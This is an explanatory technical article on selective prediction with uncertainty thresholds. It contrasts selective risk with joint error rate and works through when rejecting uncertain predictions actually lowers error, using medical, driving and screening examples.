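# Does rejecting uncertain predictions always lower the error rate? Selective prediction and the choice of an uncertainty threshold

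## How a model abstains: uncertainty scores, thresholds and coverage

In selective prediction, a system returns a model's output for some inputs and withholds it for others. Withheld cases usually go to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. When the outputs are class labels, this is called selective classification or, in older papers, classification with a reject option. The hope is that if the system withholds the outputs that look least reliable, the rest will be wrong less often.

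*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a diagnostic model that passes a case to a radiologist when it is uncertain whether a tumour is benign or malignant. Suppose a hospital runs such a classifier on its scans and sets a limit on the uncertainty it will tolerate. The classifier labels scans within the limit, and a doctor reads the rest. If the hospital lowers the limit, the classifier labels fewer scans and the doctor reads more. The hospital accepts this extra work because it expects a lower error rate among the scans the classifier still labels.

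### The threshold rule

The system needs a predictor $f$, which maps an input $x$ to a label $f(x)$, and an uncertainty score $u$, which assigns each input a number, with high numbers for predictions that look unreliable. Some authors work with a confidence score, which is the same ordering reversed, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* point out. The threshold $\tau$ is the highest uncertainty at which the system still accepts a prediction:

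$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } u(x)\le\tau\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } u(x)>\tau\end{cases}$$

Tightening the threshold means lowering $\tau$, so that the system rejects more predictions. If the system uses a confidence score instead of an uncertainty score, the inequality is reversed and tightening means raising $\tau$.

Let $X$ be an input drawn at random from the population the system will meet, and $Y$ its true label. Coverage is the share of all inputs on which the system accepts the prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among those accepted predictions:

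$$\phi(\tau)=\Pr[u(X)\le\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\Pr[f(X)\ne Y \text{ and } u(X)\le\tau]}{\phi(\tau)}$$

At full coverage the system rejects nothing, and $R$ is the ordinary error rate of $f$. At zero coverage $R$ is undefined, because its denominator, the number of accepted inputs, is zero. Dividing the number of errors on accepted inputs by the number of all inputs gives a different quantity, the joint error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined selective risk more generally, as the average loss on accepted samples for any loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this average equals $R$.

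The population probabilities are unknown, so in practice researchers estimate both quantities by counting cases in a labelled test set, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) does. The example below lists ten invented scans, A to J, in order of rising uncertainty. The classifier has mislabelled three of them, G, I and J. In each row, the threshold equals one scan's uncertainty score, so that scan is the least certain one accepted.

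| Threshold $\tau$ | Least certain accepted scan | Its label | Coverage | Accepted errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | J | wrong | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30.0% |
| 0.41 | I | wrong | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22.2% |
| 0.33 | H | right | 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.28 | G | wrong | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| 0.21 | F | right | 60% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 0.15 | E | right | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.11 | D | right | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
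| 0.07 | C | right | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| 0.04 | B | right | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.02 | A | right | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |

Each row down the table tightens the threshold enough to reject one more scan. Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard way to show how a selective predictor performs. The score is useful on these ten scans, since selective risk drops from 30% at full coverage to zero at 60%. However, rejecting H raises the risk from 1/8 to 1/7, because the classifier had labelled H correctly and the one error stays in the accepted group. With only ten scans, such a rise means very little, because chance alone can put two neighbours in the wrong order. A rise that persisted over thousands of cases would be much harder to attribute to chance.

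The curve depends only on how the score ranks the inputs. If every score and threshold were squared, each row would still accept the same scans.

Users commonly pick a point on the curve in one of two ways. They can set the highest selective risk they will tolerate and take the most coverage it allows. In the table, a 15% limit allows 80% coverage. Or they can set the minimum coverage they need and find the lowest selective risk available at that coverage or above. A hospital whose doctors have time to review only one scan in ten needs at least 90% coverage, so it must accept a selective risk of 22.2%.

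### From magnetic ink to deep networks

The idea of abstaining came out of office automation. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters from business documents, where worn printing and electrical noise corrupt the signal. The full text, in IEEE Press' *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), includes a simple rejection rule for numerals printed in magnetic ink. The machine compares the incoming signal with every character in its set and rejects it if the second-best match exceeds a preset fraction of the best one. The ratio of the two matches is in effect an uncertainty score, and the preset fraction is its threshold. Chow treated this machine as one of many possible systems and sought the one with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Where some mistakes matter more than others (a four read as an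 asterisk may do less harm than a four read as a nine), the aim became the lowest expected loss.

What people now call Chow's rule takes two lines to derive. Let a wrong label cost 1, a right label 0 and a rejection $c$. Write $p_{\max}(x)$ for the probability of the most likely class given the input $x$. Accepting that class as the label then costs $1-p_{\max}(x)$ on average, and rejecting costs $c$, so the cheapest policy is to accept exactly when

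$$1-p_{\max}(x)\le c.$$

If a wrong label is ten times as bad as sending a scan to a doctor, the system should answer only when the more likely diagnosis has a probability of at least 90%. Franc and colleagues credit this cost model to a second paper by Chow, from 1970, on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

Chow's rule uses the true class probabilities, but a trained model only estimates them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The paper proposed using a separate threshold for each class.

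El-Yaniv and Wiener adopted the term "selective classification" in 2010 and asked which combinations of risk and coverage any learner could achieve. They worked in a noise-free setting, where the learner's candidate rules include a perfect one. Their strategy guarantees zero selective risk by keeping every candidate that fits the training data without a mistake and answering only where all of these agree. The perfect rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer must be right. They proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee can cover more inputs. They also remarked that this optimal selection does not come from thresholding a soft score, which they called the commonly used heuristic.

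The guarantee assumes noise-free labels, but real labels are noisy. With infinitely many candidate rules, the learner may also have to reject every input to keep the guarantee, which El-Yaniv and Wiener showed can happen even with linear classifiers.

Research on deep networks revived the heuristic and added statistical guarantees. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) starts from a trained classifier, a labelled sample and a target such as 2% selective risk, and constructs a selection rule that meets the target with high probability. The bound holds for a single target fixed in advance, a restriction that *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) tries to remove. Geifman and El-Yaniv then built abstention into the network itself in *SelectiveNet* (2019), where one part learns to predict and another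 learns whether to accept the prediction, both trained for a chosen coverage.

These approaches aim for the lowest cost, the most coverage under a risk limit, or the least risk at a given coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that, when the underlying probabilities are known, all of them lead to the same strategy, which is to accept the inputs whose conditional risk falls below a cut-off. For class labels, the conditional risk is the probability that $f(x)$ is wrong given $x$. Inputs exactly at the cut-off may need to be accepted or rejected at random. They call an uncertainty score "proper" if it ranks inputs in the same order as their conditional risk, even if its values differ from that risk. For a fixed classifier, choosing a score is therefore a ranking problem, and the scores in common use are not guaranteed to rank inputs correctly.

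### Where the scores come from

A neural network for classification usually ends in a softmax, a function that turns the last layer's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one per class. People read these numbers as probabilities. One minus the largest of them gives an uncertainty score with no extra computation, but Rabanser warns that this score tends to be overconfident on inputs that are ambiguous, hard to classify or unrecognisable.

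Entropy uses the whole list of class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, entropy and the highest class probability rank inputs identically. With three, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an entropy of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.95. The first input is therefore more uncertain when judged by highest class probability, but less uncertain when judged by entropy.

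Another family of scores measures how stable a prediction is. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, which keeps units from depending too closely on one another. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), traces the idea of leaving dropout on after training to Gal and Ghahramani. The user runs the same input through the network many times with different units missing, then takes the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty score. This takes little compute, since there is only one network to train. But the networks with units missing all stay close to one solution, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate the uncertainty due to gaps in what the network has learned, especially far from the training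 data.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble replaces the thinned copies with separate networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train several networks, five by default, on the same task. Each network starts from its own random weights and trains on the full training set in its own random order, which is enough to make the networks differ. The older practice of giving each network a random resample, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, made results worse in their experiments.

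To predict, the user averages the class probabilities of the $M$ members with equal weight:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

The label is the class with the highest average softmax probability. Averaging the raw outputs before applying the softmax would change the confidence.

Ensembles make fewer mistakes than single networks even when they reject nothing. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a full-coverage error rate of 22.2% for one network, 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Most of the improvement comes from the first five networks, while each added network requires more computation. Gillis and Trappenberg still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, but caution that their lead over other methods narrows after proper calibration.

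An ensemble also offers a choice of scores. Suppose five networks put the probability of a malignant tumour at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on one scan, and all five put it at 0.7 on another. Both scans have an average of 0.7, so they get the same score if the hospital uses the highest average probability or the entropy of the average. They get different scores if it uses disagreement, the spread of the members' predictions, because the standard deviation is 0.14 on the first scan and zero on the second. The entropy of the average measures total uncertainty, which combines this disagreement with the uncertainty within each member's own prediction. A hospital with an ensemble therefore has to decide which score its threshold applies to, and the choice changes which scans reach the doctor.

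### Calibration and the expected shape of the curve

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is distinct from accuracy and from how well the confidence scores rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. For example, a model that labels every scan benign with 70% confidence, in a hospital where 70% of scans are benign, is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can only accept all the scans or none. Recalibration does not necessarily help a selective predictor either. Rabanser stresses that a correction that only stretches or squeezes the confidence scale keeps the inputs in the same order, so it cannot repair a bad ranking.

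Researchers who study selective prediction mostly take for granted that rejecting predictions improves accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote, "Clearly, the risk of a selective classifier can be traded-off for coverage". *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) states more carefully that rejecting more examples "can result in lower selective risk".

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wrote that the curve of accuracy against confidence threshold "should be monotonically increasing". Accuracy here is one minus the selective risk, so selective risk should never rise as the threshold tightens. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested them on a mixture of digits and images of letters. A network trained only on digits gets every letter wrong, so the best it can do is give letters low confidence. For each confidence level, the team kept the predictions with at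 least that much confidence and plotted their accuracy. Networks with dropout still had low accuracy at high confidence levels, and ensembles did much better.

One would expect a model to be more accurate on cases where its confidence is at least 90% than on cases where it is at least 80%. If the confidence is calibrated, this is correct. The model is right on 80% to 90% of the cases between the two thresholds and on at least 90% of the cases above them, so rejecting the cases in between raises the average accuracy. But accuracy may not rise if the threshold is on ensemble disagreement instead of confidence, or if the model's confidence is wrong in some range.

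## Error among accepted cases and error among all cases

In the table of ten scans, rejecting scan H raised the selective risk only because it left fewer labelled scans to divide by. If a hospital counted wrong labels per scan received instead of per scan labelled, its error rate would have stayed at one in ten.

That second count is the joint error rate. It equals selective risk multiplied by coverage:

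$$J(\tau)=\Pr[f(X)\ne Y \text{ and } u(X)\le\tau]=\phi(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

People call both quantities the "remaining error", but they can move in opposite directions. The joint error rate can never rise when the threshold is tightened. Take a tighter threshold $\tau'<\tau$. Every case accepted at $\tau'$ is also accepted at $\tau$, so every accepted error at $\tau'$ is also an accepted error at $\tau$:

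$$\{f(X)\ne Y,\ u(X)\le\tau'\}\subseteq\{f(X)\ne Y,\ u(X)\le\tau\}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad J(\tau')\le J(\tau)$$

The proof holds for any score. Even if the score is random or ranks the cases backwards, the joint error rate never rises as more cases are rejected, so a falling joint error rate is not evidence that the score works.

Selective risk has no such guarantee, because its denominator shrinks too. Suppose a model labels 1,000 cases and gets 90 wrong. Someone tightens the threshold so that the system rejects 100 cases, of which 5 were wrong. That leaves 85 errors among 900 accepted cases:

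$$J:\ \frac{90}{1000}=9.0\%\ \to\ \frac{85}{1000}=8.5\%\qquad\qquad R:\ \frac{90}{1000}=9.0\%\ \to\ \frac{85}{900}\approx 9.4\%$$

The step removed 5 errors and 95 correct answers. That 5% error rate is lower than the rate in the accepted group before the step, so the error rate among the remaining cases is slightly higher.

### Two rates under one name

The confusion between these two error rates is old. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, wrote the error probability with rejection as $P(e\mid t)$, where $t$ is the lowest class probability at which the system still answers. Their integral gives a joint error rate, the probability that a case is both accepted and misclassified, although the bar suggests a probability among accepted cases only. They correctly noted that this joint rate decreases as $t$ rises.

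Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, used "error rate" for the other quantity, dividing the accepted errors by the accepted digits only. They analysed a US government contest in machine reading of handwriting, with 58,646 digits in its main test. One of the two also classified 10,000 of the digits by eye, writing a question mark wherever a digit was ambiguous. The error rate was 1.57% when the question marks were counted as errors, and 0.35% when they were rejected, which removed 1.22% of the images. The joint error rate was also 0.35% to two decimals, since $R=J/\phi$ and coverage was almost 99%. The choice between the two rates hardly matters when a system rejects very little, but at 33% coverage selective risk is about three times the joint error rate.

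*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the joint error rate "generalized risk". This is the chance that a case entering the system will end in a silent failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the system accepts. The paper uses it to compare whole systems, including through an area score over all thresholds. Selective risk, by contrast, is the chance of failure for a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted.

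### Joint rates in safety benchmarks

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020), an early benchmark aimed at safety, used joint rates throughout. It defined the "remaining error rate" as the number of confident but wrong predictions divided by the total number of samples, and the "remaining accuracy rate" as the number of confident and correct predictions divided by the same total.

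They compared five methods: softmax confidence, dropout left on for 100 passes, deep ensembles of seven networks, and two that need only one pass, learned confidence and evidential deep learning. Learned confidence adds a second output that the network trains to predict how far to trust the first. Evidential deep learning outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. They tested the methods on MNIST digits, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and German traffic signs in 43 classes. Most methods ran on a simple six-layer network, but they used a deeper one for learned confidence because it worked better there. They left evidential deep learning out of the traffic-sign results because it performed poorly on that data. For each method, they raised the confidence threshold from 0 towards 1 in steps of 0.005 and plotted remaining accuracy against remaining error.

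Ensembles gave the best results on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, Henne and colleagues reported that the remaining error rate could fall from almost 12% to 2% if a remaining accuracy rate of 75% was acceptable. To convert this to selective risk, add the two rates to get coverage:

$$\phi=2\%+75\%=77\%,\qquad R=\frac{2}{77}\approx 2.6\%$$

At full coverage the selective risk was also almost 12%, so it too fell steeply over this range. The system rejected 23% of all images, and errors made up about 10 of those 23 percentage points. The error rate was therefore more than 40% among rejected images, compared with 12% among all images. This shows that the scores helped identify likely errors on CIFAR-10.

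But the curves would have looked normal even if the scores had failed for part of the range. Both axes show joint rates, and neither rate can rise when the threshold tightens, so every such curve runs down and to the left. In the example of 1,000 cases above, tightening the threshold would move a point from 9.0% remaining error and 91.0% remaining accuracy to 8.5% and 81.5%, which would look like an ordinary step on the plot. To see that selective risk rose, a reader would have to draw a line from the origin to each point and notice that the second line is flatter. This is hard to do by eye on the published plots because their vertical axes start at 60% or higher.

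The remaining accuracy rate is also accuracy times coverage, a product that one group tried to maximise and then abandoned. Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, averaged three kinds of classifier to diagnose worn bearings from vibration recordings. An earlier version of their analysis chose the threshold with the highest product. They removed it after noticing that

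$$\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{accepted}}\times\frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all}}=\frac{\text{accepted and correct}}{\text{all}}$$

Loosening the threshold can add correct answers to the accepted group but never remove them, so the product is highest at or near full coverage whatever the data. In their main test, on a motor speed absent from training, the ensemble was right on 40.64% of recordings, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 50.03%. Maximizing the product would have meant accepting nearly all of that ensemble's output. They now plot selective risk against coverage instead.

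A joint rate can also mislead when someone reads it as a selective one. Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero (2026), in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, set thresholds for software that outlines tumours and organs before radiotherapy. They score each outline by its overlap with the reference outline, on a scale from 0 to 1 called the Dice score. For a certainty threshold $t$ and a quality standard $Q$, they define a gain and a risk:

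$$g(t)=\Pr[\text{certainty}\ge t,\ \text{quality}\ge Q],\qquad r(t)=\Pr[\text{certainty}\ge t,\ \text{quality}<Q]$$

They then pick the threshold with the highest gain among those that keep $r(t)$ within a tolerance set by clinicians. The choice is simple because the gain and $r(t)$ both fall as $t$ rises. If one threshold meets the tolerance, every stricter one does too, so the loosest threshold that meets it has the highest gain.

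In their worked example, the tolerance is 5%, the standard is a Dice score of 0.7 and the gain is at least 27%, with 95% confidence. They conclude that less than 5% of automated segmentations will fall below the standard, but the 5% is a share of all segmentations. If 27% of all segmentations are accepted and good and 5% are accepted and poor, the software automates 32%, and 5/32, or about 16%, of the automated outlines a clinician receives are poor. The paper's figure for cases left to experts, at most 68%, fits this reading, since 27, 5 and 68 add up to 100.

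The paper contains a rough check on selective risk. It calls a workflow unsafe if the gain does not exceed the risk taken, and when the two are equal, half of the accepted outlines are poor. Most workflows on pancreas scans were unsafe by this definition.

### What happens to the rejected cases

Neither rate includes what happens after a rejection. In a car or a hospital, a fallback has to take over, and it makes mistakes and takes time.

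Henne and colleagues describe a "safety envelope", a standard engineering arrangement for components that engineers cannot fully trust. The envelope surrounds the neural network and monitors it continuously. When it detects a fault, it isolates the network and switches to a separate, verified path. The network's uncertainty score is one of the signals it can use.

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, worked out what this demands of the score. Both worked on automated driving, and they object to the idea of making a neural network safe by itself, since only the whole car can be safe or unsafe. Engineers first list the faults that matter, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. They then design a way to detect each fault and a way to react to it. For detection, the two recommend testing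 how many faults the uncertainty threshold catches, without worrying about what a particular uncertainty value means. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls the share of faults caught "diagnostic coverage", which has nothing to do with coverage in selective prediction. If the faults are wrong labels, it equals

$$1-\frac{J(\tau)}{J(\text{full coverage})}$$

Diagnostic coverage is 5/90, or about 6%, for the 1,000 cases and roughly 83% for the CIFAR-10 result. Since it depends only on the joint error rate, it can never fall when the threshold tightens, so it cannot reveal a rise in selective risk either. It also ignores false alarms. A monitor that rejects everything has a diagnostic coverage of 100% and a joint error rate of zero but, as Henne and colleagues point out, leaves the system permanently in fallback mode.

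To judge a threshold, one has to add up the harm on both sides of it. Let $r(x)$ now be the probability that the model is wrong on input $x$, and $h(x)$ the probability that the fallback is wrong on it. Let $d$ be the cost of the delay and effort of one rejection, measured in wrong labels. Total harm per case is then

$$H(\tau)=J(\tau)+\Pr[\text{fallback wrong and } u(X)>\tau]+d\,\bigl(1-\phi(\tau)\bigr)$$

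On average, an accepted input adds $r(x)$ to this total and a rejected one adds $h(x)+d$. As in the derivation of Chow's rule, the system should therefore accept exactly when

$$r(x)\le h(x)+d$$

If the fallback is equally reliable on all inputs, the right-hand side is a constant equal to Chow's rejection cost $c$, which is the sum of the fallback's error rate and the penalty for the delay. A safe stop produces no label, so in that case $h(x)$ is the expected harm of stopping.

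Chow's second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), related the error and rejection rates under this rule. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result that the slope of the curve of joint error against rejections equals the rejection threshold. To see why, suppose the score is the true error probability and the system currently rejects everything above $t$. The next cases it would reject are wrong with probability $t$, so rejecting a small further share $\delta$ of all inputs lowers the joint error rate by $t\delta$ and adds $c\delta$ in fallback costs. This reduces the total cost while $t$ is above $c$, though each further rejection removes fewer errors than the last.

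The same reasoning limits how many cases go to the fallback. Under Chow's rule, every rejected case has an error probability above $c$, so the rejected share times $c$ cannot exceed the model's full-coverage error rate. Hellman and Raviv derived this bound. With a 9% error rate at full coverage and $c=0.3$, the fallback would receive at most 30% of the cases. If it receives more, the system's score does not match the true error probabilities.

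### When a rise in selective risk does harm

Rejecting a group of cases reduces total errors only if the fallback makes fewer errors on that group than the model does. The selective risk of the accepted cases does not affect this comparison. The table shows four ways to reject 100 of the earlier 1,000 cases, on which the model makes 90 errors. It leaves out delay for now.

| Model's errors on the 100 | Fallback's errors on the 100 | Joint error rate after | Selective risk after | Total errors after |
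|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.5% | 9.4% | 87 |
| 5 | 8 | 8.5% | 9.4% | 93 |
| 12 | 2 | 7.8% | 8.7% | 80 |
| 12 | 15 | 7.8% | 8.7% | 93 |

Rejection prevents three errors in the first row even though selective risk rises, and causes three in the last row even though selective risk falls. The joint error rate improves in all four rows, including the two where total errors increase. If a hundred extra reviews delay other patients and the delay does more harm than three errors would, rejection is a net loss in the first row as well.

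If the aim is to minimize total harm, a rise in selective risk is not in itself a reason to reject less. The joint error rate is enough to track the model's share of that harm, provided someone also measures the fallback's share. If the fallback almost never errs and costs little, the joint error rate reflects nearly all of the total harm.

Real fallbacks are rarely that good. Research on "learning to defer", in which a system learns when to hand a case to an expert, includes the expert's mistakes in the objective. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) separates the expert's loss from the additional cost of calling the expert, as $h(x)$ and $d$ do above. When the fallback is a second model, *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that each wrong decision about whether to defer increases the expected loss in proportion to the difference between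 the two models' error probabilities. If a scan is as hard for the doctor as for the classifier, passing it on does not lower the expected error, however uncertain the classifier is.

People and models have different strengths, which can be useful. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested a deferral model on about 150,000 wildlife camera images from the Serengeti. The model deferred 1,297 of them to people, and the classifier was 57.7% accurate on those and 97.8% accurate on the rest. More than half of the deferred images were empty, because people tend to make their mistakes on images with animals. By the paper's estimate, reviewing only the deferred images would take at most about 3 hours a month, compared with 302 hours for all the images.

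The fallback's error rate can also change during a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared, dropped from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. False alarms therefore rose from about 17 to 28 per hundred cancer-free cases. A threshold that lowers total harm at the start of a shift could raise it a few hours later. Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks the expert's recent record and defers less when that record worsens.

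Even an alert expert may decide differently after a model abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time when working alone and 50% of the time when shown the AI's wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the loss. But clinicians told that the model had deferred to them missed significantly more patients who needed treatment than clinicians working without AI. Many simulations of selective prediction take $h(x)$ from people working alone, and this experiment suggests that those values can be too optimistic. It also shows why a requirement should count missed treatments separately from unnecessary ones. The monotonicity proof holds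 for each type of accepted error separately, but it does not cover the fallback's errors.

### Which rate a safety requirement should limit

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer guarantees for both rates and a way to choose between them. A limit on the joint rate suits a user who wants to cap total expected harm. If the expected loss per incoming case is at most $\alpha$, the expected total over $m$ cases is at most $\alpha m$, however many the system accepts. A limit on selective risk suits a user who wants to accept only low-risk cases. They note that a procedure can satisfy a joint limit while accepting only a few, comparatively risky cases.

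A fixed limit on errors among all cases suits cancer screening, because the programme is responsible for everyone it invites. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (2022) simulated AI clearance on 122,969 Norwegian examinations and reported outcomes per examination screened. Two radiologists reading every examination had found cancer in 0.61% of them. The estimated detection rate was 0.60% if the AI cleared the half it found least suspicious, and 0.53% if it cleared all but those at the most suspicious of its ten score levels. The second policy would miss roughly a hundred cancers that the radiologists had found. An administrator can weigh that number against the reading time saved without knowing the error rate among cleared women.

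A woman who has just received an all-clear from the AI needs to know the error rate among cleared examinations. Similarly, a doctor deciding whether to check an accepted output needs the error rate among accepted outputs. If the doctor checks less because the system has become stricter, a rise in selective risk does harm that the joint error rate does not capture.

Selective risk also matters when the number of accepted cases stays the same. Drug discovery, one of Bai and Jin's applications, can work this way. A laboratory might always test 900 compounds, drawing on a larger library if the model rejects some. At a selective risk of 9.0%, it wastes 81 tests. If tightening the threshold raises the risk to 9.4%, it wastes about 85, even though the joint error rate per compound in the library has gone down.

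A joint limit needs a second condition, because a system that never answers meets it. The second condition could be a minimum coverage or, better, a limit on total harm, including harm from the fallback. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* takes a related approach, certifying selective risk together with a utility that adds the value of accepted inputs and subtracts a penalty for each abstention.

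A limit on selective risk has a different weakness, which is that rejecting more cases can cause a model to exceed it. Suppose the selective risk for the 1,000 cases must be at most 9.2%. The model meets this requirement at full coverage, where its selective risk is 9.0%. If an engineer tightens the threshold as a precaution and rejects the 100 cases that contain 5 errors, the selective risk rises to 9.4%, above the limit.

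## The condition under which rejection lowers the error rate

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, selective risk rose because the newly rejected cases had an error rate of 5%, lower than the 9% for all the cases accepted before the threshold changed. The same comparison determines whether selective risk rises or falls for any score and any two thresholds.

Suppose the system tightens its threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. The cases accepted so far then split into a slice, with uncertainty between $\tau'$ and $\tau$, which the system now rejects, and the cases it keeps. Let $w$ be the slice's share of the cases accepted so far, and $e_S$ the error rate within the slice. Selective risk before the step is a weighted average:

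$$R(\tau)=(1-w)\,R(\tau')+w\,e_S,\qquad w=\frac{\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau')}{\phi(\tau)}$$

Rearranging gives the change:

$$R(\tau')-R(\tau)=w\,[R(\tau')-e_S]=\frac{w}{1-w}\,[R(\tau)-e_S]$$

So selective risk falls exactly when the slice has a higher error rate than the cases the system keeps. Comparing the slice with everything accepted before the step gives the same answer, because the error rate before the step is a weighted average of the rates for the slice and the kept cases. In the example, $w$ is 0.1, so selective risk rises by $(0.1/0.9)\times(9\%-5\%)$, or about 0.44 percentage points, from 9.0% to 9.4%.

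*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposes a related measure, rejection quality, which divides the odds of error among rejected cases by the odds of error among all cases. A value above 1 means that selective risk is lower than at full coverage. In this example, it is $(5/95)/(90/910)$, or about 0.53.

Rejection quality pools everything rejected since full coverage, so it can miss a rise in selective risk at the latest step. Suppose the system had first rejected 100 cases with 30 errors, which lowers selective risk from 9.0% to 6.7%, and then another 100 with 2 errors, which raises it to 7.3%. Rejection quality after both steps is still about 1.9. A wide slice can miss a rise for the same reason. In the table of ten scans, going straight from 80% to 60% coverage rejects G and H together and lowers the risk from 12.5%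 to zero, although rejecting H alone raises it.

To find every rise, one has to make the slices very thin. Let $e(t)$ be the error rate among cases whose score is exactly $t$, and suppose the scores have a density $g$, so that no large group of cases shares one score. The joint error rate then changes at the rate $e(\tau)g(\tau)$ and coverage at the rate $g(\tau)$. Since $R=J/\phi$, the quotient rule gives

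$$\frac{dR}{d\tau}=\frac{g(\tau)}{\phi(\tau)}\,[e(\tau)-R(\tau)]$$

Lowering the threshold $\tau$ rejects the cases right at the threshold, so it lowers selective risk when those cases are wrong more often than the average accepted case.

### From one step to the whole curve

Lowering the threshold never raises selective risk if and only if $e(\tau)\ge R(\tau)$ at every threshold. A simpler sufficient condition is that the error rate $e(t)$ never decreases as uncertainty $t$ increases. Suppose this condition holds and we lower the threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau'$. The cases we still keep have scores of at most $\tau'$, so their error rate is at most $e(\tau')$. The newly rejected cases have higher scores, so their error rate is at least $e(\tau')$, and rejecting them cannot raise the risk.

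The simpler condition is sufficient but not necessary. The table shows two invented classifiers, each with four equal-sized groups of cases. All cases in a group have the same score, so a threshold can fall only between groups.

| Group, most certain first | Coverage if it is the last group accepted | Error rate in group, classifier 1 | Selective risk, classifier 1 | Error rate in group, classifier 2 | Selective risk, classifier 2 |
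|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2% | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 6.0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 75% | 8% | 6.7% | 4% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 20% | 10.0% | 20% | 9.0% |

Classifier 1 is wrong less often on group 3 than on group 2, although group 3 is more uncertain according to its score. Its selective risk still falls at every step, because group 3's error rate of 8% is above the 6% average for groups 1 and 2. Classifier 2 has an error rate of only 4% on group 3, so rejecting that group raises its selective risk from 5.3% to 6.0%. Rejection can therefore lower selective risk at every step even if the error rate dips from one group to the next, provided each group's error rate is above the average for all the more certain cases.

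### The premise that carries the weight

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) write in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* that users expect fewer errors among the remaining predictions as the tolerance for uncertainty gets stricter. The usual argument is that uncertainty tracks the chance of error, so rejecting the most uncertain cases lowers the error rate among the rest.

The second premise is true by construction, since a threshold on the score always removes the highest scores. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, where "tracks" is ambiguous. It could mean only that wrong predictions tend to be more uncertain than right ones. That is true of classifier 2, for which a randomly chosen wrong prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 68% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure is the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of the quality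 of uncertainty scores, and random scores would give 50%. Yet the argument's conclusion is false for classifier 2 at group 3.

"Tracks" could also mean that the error rate never decreases as uncertainty increases. This premise would make the argument valid, but it is a much stronger claim, and a good ROC figure does not establish it.

### Calibration is enough, and more than enough

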